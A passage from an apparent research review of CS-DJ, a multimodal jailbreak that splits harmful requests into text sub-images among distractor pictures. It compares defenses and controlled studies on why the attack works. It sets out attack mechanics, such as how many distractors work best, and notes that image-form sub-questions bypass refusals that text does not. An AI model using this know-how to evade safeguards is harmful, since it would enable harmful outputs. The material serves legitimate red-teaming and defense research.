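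None of the three defenses did much against MML, and JailGuard and CIDER hardly affected FigStep. If the defenses were detecting harmful intent, they should have helped more against those attacks too. They may instead be reacting to something about composite images, or making the small text harder for the model to read. Either effect would also interfere with harmless collages, slides and pages of screenshots. For example, the model could easily give different answers about a harmless picture with many parts when JailGuard alters it.

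Jia and colleagues show that these defenses can stop CS-DJ, but they report no false refusal rates for any of them, so their results don't show whether the defenses are practical. A filter that blocked 86% of all composites at random would leave a success rate of 0.14 × 23.00, or about 3.2%, the same as JailGuard and CIDER achieved. Such a filter would be useless in practice because it would also block 86% of harmless composites.

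AdaShield-S adds a fixed safety prompt to the user's request. This cut the attack's success rate by more than half, which suggests that GPT-4o can often find the harmful request in a composite when prompted to look for one. That counts against the idea that the composite overloads the model too much for it to notice the request. The prompt may also have made GPT-4o more likely to refuse composites in general, and only a test with harmless images could rule this out.

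DPS uses the model's output on partial views of an image to check its response to the whole image. ECSO has the model review its own answer and, if the answer seems harmful, replaces the image with a written description and sends the request again. More than half of the successful attacks still worked with ECSO, although converting the image to text should restore most refusals if harmful requests succeed only because they are in image form. The model may have failed to flag its own answers as harmful, or the description may have contained the same mild sub-questions.

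Guard classifiers, which are separate models that inspect the input and decide whether to block it, did little to stop CS-DJ, perhaps because they also have to read the sub-images and put the parts together. Yihang Chen and colleagues got similar results with their own variant, which replaces the photographs with pictures of unrelated questions. The larger version of GuardReasoner-VL lowered the variant's success rate by 3 to 9 points on three Qwen models, and OpenAI's moderation service didn't lower it at all. Training a guard on such attacks might help. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) describes a guard model that examines a model's reasoning as well as its answer. Its training data includes 331 CS-DJ examples, compared with 2,876 from FigStep.

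Attacks should be easier to detect with output filters, which examine the finished answer regardless of the image's layout. MLLM-Protector, which detects harmful answers and rewrites them, cut MML's success rate to nearly zero but left CS-DJ's at 14.87%. Llama Guard 3 removed about two-thirds of MML's successes but only a fifth of CS-DJ's. CS-DJ answers may therefore be milder or more fragmentary than MML answers, even when they pass the three-score rule. If so, CS-DJ's success rate overstates its harm relative to MML.

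The same benchmark includes two defenses that change the model or how it generates text. VLGuard fine-tunes the model on safe and unsafe examples with images, and CoCa adjusts next-token probabilities according to a written safety prompt. Jia and colleagues tested both on LLaVA-1.5, where CS-DJ had a success rate of 0% even without a defense, so the results don't show whether either one works against CS-DJ. VLGuard reduced another attack's success rate from about 20% to 1.20%. Repeating the test on a model that is vulnerable to CS-DJ would help check whether composites work because they are unfamiliar to the model.

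*DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) considers false refusals. Its defense extracts text and the main objects from an image, describes them in words and has the model check the description together with the request. The paper tests this defense on attacks from MM-SafetyBench and on harmless questions from MM-Vet, a general benchmark for multimodal models, but not on CS-DJ. A convincing test for CS-DJ would also need harmless collages, since a defense could handle ordinary pictures correctly and still reject most harmless collages.

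### Screening sub-images by entropy and file size

A defense that needs less computation would measure how much visual information an image contains and block suspicious images before they reach the model. Boyuan Chen and colleagues tested this on individual sub-images using pixel entropy, which is high when the pixel values are varied, and the size of the compressed JPEG file. The harmless examples were photographs, flyers and similar pictures from the web, and all sub-images had the same dimensions.

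Neither file size nor entropy reliably distinguished attack sub-images from harmless ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack sub-image scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. File size had an AUC of 0.63, and a threshold that caught 80% of the attack sub-images also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. Entropy had an AUC of 0.42, partly because the text sub-images are plainer than photographs. Combining the two measures raised the AUC to 0.68, but a threshold that caught 80% of the attack sub-images then flagged 76% of the harmless ones.

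The test may have been too easy for the filter, because nine of every twelve attack sub-images were computer-generated scenes, whereas CS-DJ normally uses ordinary photographs. A filter that examines one sub-image at a time can't recognize an ordinary photograph as part of an attack. It could flag only the text sub-images, and harmless flyers and screenshots also contain text. A filter that examines the whole composite would have more information, but Boyuan Chen and colleagues didn't test one in this experiment.

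### Newer models

All the models in the table of CS-DJ rates date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones. *PHANTOM* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were about equally robust to image attacks and that GPT models were less robust, although they also gave complete responses more often. Safety training remained relatively weak for text embedded in images, which CS-DJ also uses.

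However, success rates for other attacks are poor predictors of the rate for CS-DJ. In tests by Boyuan Chen and colleagues, CS-DJ had similar success rates on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, but MML succeeded for at most 2% of requests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and more than 80% on GPT-4o.

Still, some models do well or badly across quite different tests. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined 272 harmful aims with different wordings and images to make 16,320 test items, none of which used CS-DJ. Of the 16 models tested, attacks succeeded least often against GPT-5, at 2.17% on average, and most often against GLM-4.6V, at 78.38%. These results match the low CS-DJ rate for GPT-5 and the 84% that Boyuan Chen and colleagues measured for an older GLM model.

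*When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (2026) argues that safety depends partly on the steps a model takes before answering. According to the paper, letting a model use image tools as it reasons may make it safer, though the tools can also open new routes for attack. CS-DJ's success rate against a model that answers directly may therefore not apply to a product that lets the same model examine the image with tools first.

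## Is visual complexity the cause? Studies from late 2025 and 2026

CS-DJ still works on many newer models, but success rates alone can't explain why. Three later studies provide evidence about the cause. Zhou et al. varied the number of distractors, Yihang Chen et al. replaced the photographs with written questions, and Boyuan Chen et al. tried to change one property of the composite image at a time.

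### The number of distractors

Zhou and colleagues published their study in November 2025 and have since revised it. They ran CS-DJ on three models with 3 to 15 distractors, using 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and GPT-4o as the judge. These are the success rates in percent:

| Distractors | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Doubao-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.5 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
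| 6 | 33.0 | 37.5 | 34.5 |
| 9 | 39.5 | 42.0 | 40.0 |
| 12 | 35.0 | 37.0 | 36.1 |
| 15 | 29.5 | 21.0 | 28.0 |

All three rates peaked at nine distractors, the default in the original method. With 200 requests, the margin of error for comparing two rates is about 9 points, so the rates at nine were not clearly higher than those at six or twelve. The rise from three to nine and the fall from nine to fifteen both exceed the margin, though the fall on GPT-4o only just does. A second run on GPT-4o, with 2,000 requests from another collection, also peaked at nine (37.50%, against 33.55% at six and 31.30% at twelve). Both of those differences exceed that run's margin of about 3 points.

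The evidence from Qwen2.5-VL-7B is less clear. In the second run, its rate also peaked with nine distractors, at 56.80%, but Zhou and colleagues report 48.85% elsewhere for the same model, requests and number of distractors. If the lower figure is right, the rate peaked with six distractors, at 52.50%.

Zhou and colleagues found the same rise and fall with two other image attacks. They call the pattern "weak-OOD", meaning that a mild shift away from familiar inputs helps an attack more than no shift or a strong one. For CS-DJ, though, nine photographs count as a mild shift only because success peaked at that number. The test also has no condition without distractors, so it doesn't measure what the first three contribute.

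The fall after nine counts against the simplest version of the distraction hypothesis, in which more complexity always weakens refusal further. Resizing may cause the fall. If the model shrinks large composites to a fixed size, each added photograph leaves less room for the text sub-images, until the model can no longer read them.

### Refusal and understanding

To explain the peak, Zhou and colleagues split the attack success rate into three factors:

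A(s) = I(s)[1 − r(s)]q(s)

Here s is the strength of the manipulation, for example the number of distractors, and A(s) is the probability that the attack succeeds. I(s) is the probability that the model still understands enough of the harmful intent. r(s) is the probability that it refuses, given that it understands. q(s) is the probability that it gives the harmful help, given that it understands and does not refuse.

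An example with invented numbers shows how a peak can arise:

| Strength | I | r | q | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.076 |
| Mild | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.405 |
| Strong | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.180 |

Refusals keep falling as the manipulation gets stronger, but success peaks in the middle because the model eventually loses track of the request. In terms of relative change,

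A′/A = −r′/(1 − r) + I′/I + q′/q

so success rises as long as the gain from fewer refusals outweighs the losses in understanding and in the quality of the answers.

The formula follows from the rules of probability and holds regardless of why refusals fall. Milder wording would lower r(s) just as distraction would, so a peak doesn't show which one reduced refusals. However, the formula assumes that every success requires the model to understand the harmful intent, which fits CS-DJ less well than other attacks. A model might answer three mild sub-questions without recognizing the harmful request they form together, and the judge might still count the answer as harmful.

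The empirical claim is that mild manipulation weakens a model's refusals more than its understanding. The evidence comes from a different attack, which cuts a harmful image into blocks and shuffles them. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled four blocks, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 84.11% to 73.52%, while the share of inputs it correctly labeled harmful barely changed (38.80% to 37.64%). Measurements inside Qwen2.5-VL showed a similar pattern: signals related to refusal dropped sharply in the middle and late layers, while the representation of the whole input stayed fairly stable.

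The labeling task may be a poor measure of understanding. GPT-5 refused 97.74% of the unshuffled inputs but labeled only 5.61% of them harmful, so the labels do not reflect much of what leads it to refuse. Zhou and colleagues did not take any of these measurements on CS-DJ composites. They call their account "an evidence-consistent interpretation rather than a demonstrated causal mechanism."

One of their experiments bears on whether the attacks work because the inputs are unfamiliar or because they overload the model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to refuse 500 harmful requests written as FigStep images. On 50 new requests, FigStep's success rate fell from 48% to 2%, but the shuffling attack's fell only from 50% to 32%. Training on one kind of image therefore restored refusals mainly for that kind, as one would expect if unfamiliarity were the problem. They did not run the same experiment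 with CS-DJ composites, which would have been more informative.

### Written questions instead of photographs

The variant by Yihang Chen and colleagues, which keeps the split request but uses written distractors, had a higher success rate than CS-DJ on all six models and both sets of requests. The table gives its lead in percentage points:

| Model | Original 750 requests | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
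| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.73 | 15.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.14 | 13.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1.33 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.53 | 14.33 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.27 | 15.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.47 | 0.33 |

On Qwen3-VL-30B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lead is within the margin of error for both sets (about 5 points for the original requests and 8 for HEx-PHI). Even a tie would mean that the attack doesn't need photographs. A grid of short questions contains no scenes or objects, so specifically visual complexity seems unnecessary. Yihang Chen and colleagues propose "semantic distraction" instead, in which unrelated topics keep the model from connecting the parts of the request.

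Their comparison does not isolate the effect of distractor type, though, because the variant also changed the look and placement of the text sub-images. On the two smaller Qwen models, changing only the placement shifted the success rate by up to 13 and 17 points, about as much as the variant's lead over CS-DJ.

Further tests on the Qwen models separate some of the factors that the original experiments left together. They used the original 750 requests, and the rates are in percent:

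| Setup | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split request, nine written distractors | 48.13 | 52.67 | 57.60 |
| Split request, no distractors | 30.53 | 27.20 | 56.53 |
| Whole request, nine written distractors | 12.13 | 9.07 | 22.13 |
| Split request and distractors as ordinary text | 20.13 | 11.60 | 20.27 |

The distractors raised the success rate by about 18 and 25 points on the two smaller models but by only 1 point on the largest, well within the margin of error. More than half of the requests succeeded on Qwen3-VL-30B without any distractors, although Yihang Chen and colleagues describe the attack as "ineffective" without them. The largest model may be harder to distract, as the overload explanation predicts, but this did not make it safer.

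Splitting the request mattered on all three models. When the request was left whole and surrounded by nine distractors, it succeeded at most 22.13% of the time. The original experiments didn't include this condition. The result doesn't show how much the distractors contributed, though, because there is no success rate for the whole request without them.

The last row shows that mild wording isn't enough either. When the model received the same kind of sub-questions and distractors in plain text instead of images, the attack's success rate fell by 28 to 41 points. Whatever protects these models against split requests works much less well when the parts arrive as images rather than text.

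### A rule for assigning causes

The most direct test of the complexity claim is an October 2026 study by Boyuan Chen and colleagues. They kept the harmful instruction identical across conditions and measured the images before showing them to any model. The properties included the number of sub-images, pixel entropy, compressed file size, CLIP similarity to the request, and whether the distractors were photographs, generated scenes or noise.

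They attribute a difference in success to a property only if no other measured property differs between the two conditions. If several properties differ, they call the result "jointly attributed" and don't credit any single one. Yang and colleagues' comparison of similar and contrasting photographs would probably fall into that category.

For the main comparisons, they collected three answers to each of 313 requests. They then used a permutation test, which shuffles the condition labels within each request to see how often chance produces an equally large difference. Five of their 13 main tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and the rule assigned a cause to only one of them. They disclose that they fixed the rule after collecting the data, so the result needs to be replicated with the analysis fixed in advance.

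Boyuan Chen and colleagues stopped using one of their early experiments as evidence for the complexity claim after an audit found a flaw in it. The attack's success rate against GPT-4o had risen from 0.3% with one sub-image to 4.8% with four and 30.7% with twelve. However, only the composites with twelve sub-images contained the text sub-images. The smaller ones didn't show the model the request at all, so the rise may not have come from added complexity.

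Adding a harmless, unrelated picture to the bare requests did not make GPT-4o easier to jailbreak. The attack success rate was 0.0% with the picture, 1.3% without it, and 28.4% with a CS-DJ composite. By contrast, a blank square had been enough to weaken LLaVA-1.5's safeguards. Besides adding distractors, the composite splits the request and turns it into pictures, so this control is only weak evidence about the distractors' effect.

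### One, three or nine different pictures

To test variety separately, Boyuan Chen and colleagues kept the number of sub-images at twelve. They used the same three text sub-images each time and filled the other nine places with crops of one picture, with three pictures or with nine. On Gemma-3-4B, the success rates were 46.0%, 46.0% and 45.4%. On Qwen3-VL-8B, they were 18.5%, 20.8% and 22.0%, and the difference between the first and last was not statistically significant (p = 0.25). A smaller test with 120 other requests found no significant difference either.

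Yang and colleagues had gained 7.87 points on GPT-4o by replacing nine copies of a photograph with nine different photographs. The two results are compatible, because crops of one picture differ from each other more than exact copies do. Boyuan Chen and colleagues also estimate that their paired comparisons cannot reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 to 10 points. They could therefore have missed a gain of about 8 points on Qwen, but that is less likely on Gemma, where the rates were flat.

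### Noise and photographs

In another experiment, Boyuan Chen and colleagues changed what the nine distractors showed. The table gives success rates in percent, with one answer per request. It omits Claude Sonnet 4.5 because Anthropic's interface blocked every noise composite.

| Distractors | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-4B | GLM-4.1V-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 24 | 19 | 73 | 85 |
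| Unrelated photographs | 31 | 24 | 41 | 86 |
| Scenes generated for the request | 29 | 29 | 66 | 84 |
| Scenes generated for another request | 27 | 17 | 60 | 81 |

On Qwen, the gap between noise and photographs shrank to 0.2 points (p = 0.85) when the researchers used three answers per request. On GPT-4o, contrasting photographs had scored almost 24 points higher than noise in the original experiments. In this study the difference on GPT-4o was only 7 points, and it was not quite significant after correction (p = 0.055).

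Boyuan Chen and colleagues did not test the three text sub-images without distractors, so their Qwen result could mean either that noise and photographs weaken refusal equally or that neither has much effect. Yang and colleagues included that baseline for GPT-4o and found that noise added almost nothing, so their experiment is better evidence on whether noise distracts the model.

The results on Gemma are harder to reconcile with the complexity claim. Noise had a success rate 32 points higher than photographs, and even squares of flat color reached 57.8%. Blurring the photographs raised their rate from 40.9% to 55.3%, and scrambling them beyond recognition raised it to 60.7%. Sharp, recognizable photographs, which the original method relies on, were the least effective distractors on this model.

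### Pictures related to the request

Under the attribution rule, only one difference can be credited to a single property, the relatedness of the images to the request. Boyuan Chen and colleagues generated scenes to match each request, then swapped them between requests so that each composite showed scenes made for a different request. The swap left average entropy, file size and the number of sub-images practically unchanged. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it lowered the success rate by 11.9 points, from 23.2% to 11.3% over three answers per request. The drop was larger when scored by a second judge.

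This counts against the assumption behind choosing contrasting images, that pictures unlike the request distract better. It also counts against the claim that the content of the sub-images hardly matters. However, the swapped scenes still came from harmful requests, mostly in a different category of harm, and a violent scene beside a question about fraud might itself prompt a refusal. To check this, the researchers swapped scenes only within the same category, and the drop was still 8.9 points. They did not test harmless, unrelated generated scenes, which would show whether the harmful content of the swapped scenes caused the drop.

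No other model showed a significant effect. On GPT-4o, the comparison closest to the original is between unrelated photographs and scenes generated for the request. The generated scenes did 2 points worse, with a 95% interval from 8 points worse to 3 points better. Yang and colleagues found an 11.20-point advantage for contrasting photographs, which is outside that interval, but their similar distractors were real photographs and probably resembled the requests less closely than the generated scenes did.

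### Padding and attention

Some of the variation comes from properties that none of the hypotheses mention. On Gemma, the success rate was 60% when the photographs were padded to fit their places, as in the original method, and 41% when Boyuan Chen and colleagues stretched them instead. This 19-point gap is larger than the relatedness effect on Qwen. Padding left 84% of the pixels white, compared with 33% for stretching, so the plainer image had the higher rate. But the two versions also resized the photographs differently, and each rate rests on one answer per request. An attribution rule that covers only measured properties can't exclude a hidden difference of this kind.

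The same study has a better test of attention than the original paper's single pair of maps. If distractors work by drawing attention away from the request, the text sub-images should receive less attention in conditions where the attack succeeds more often. They fill three of the twelve places, so an even spread would give them 25% of the model's attention to the image. They received 39% to 47% on Qwen and about 25% on Gemma. On Qwen, swapping the related scenes halved the success rate but changed the text sub-images' share of attention by less than 0.2 percentage points. These averages may miss brief or local effects, but they don't support the idea that the photographs draw attention away from the text.

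### What the controlled tests leave open

No study has fully tested Yang and colleagues' claim. They treat both the number of sub-images and the diversity of the distractors as part of complexity, but Boyuan Chen and colleagues varied the diversity and kept the number at twelve. When Zhou and colleagues varied the number of distractors on GPT-4o, attack success rose between three and nine. Yihang Chen and colleagues also found a rise on Qwen3-VL-8B with written distractors. In both studies, adding distractors may also have changed other things, such as the size of the text.

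The choice of models also limits these findings. The strongest controlled evidence against the claim comes from Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-4B, two small open models, while Yang and colleagues ran their component experiments on GPT-4o. Results often differ between the two small models, so results from either one don't reliably predict how a large commercial model responds.

The judge adds further uncertainty. On FigStep variants, its agreement with the human annotator had a Cohen's kappa of 0.594, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Random errors by the judge would tend to hide real differences, so they weaken the findings of no effect more than the finding of a drop on Qwen.

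A more decisive experiment would vary the number of sub-images while keeping the text sub-images visible and equally legible. Boyuan Chen and colleagues describe such a test but have not run it.
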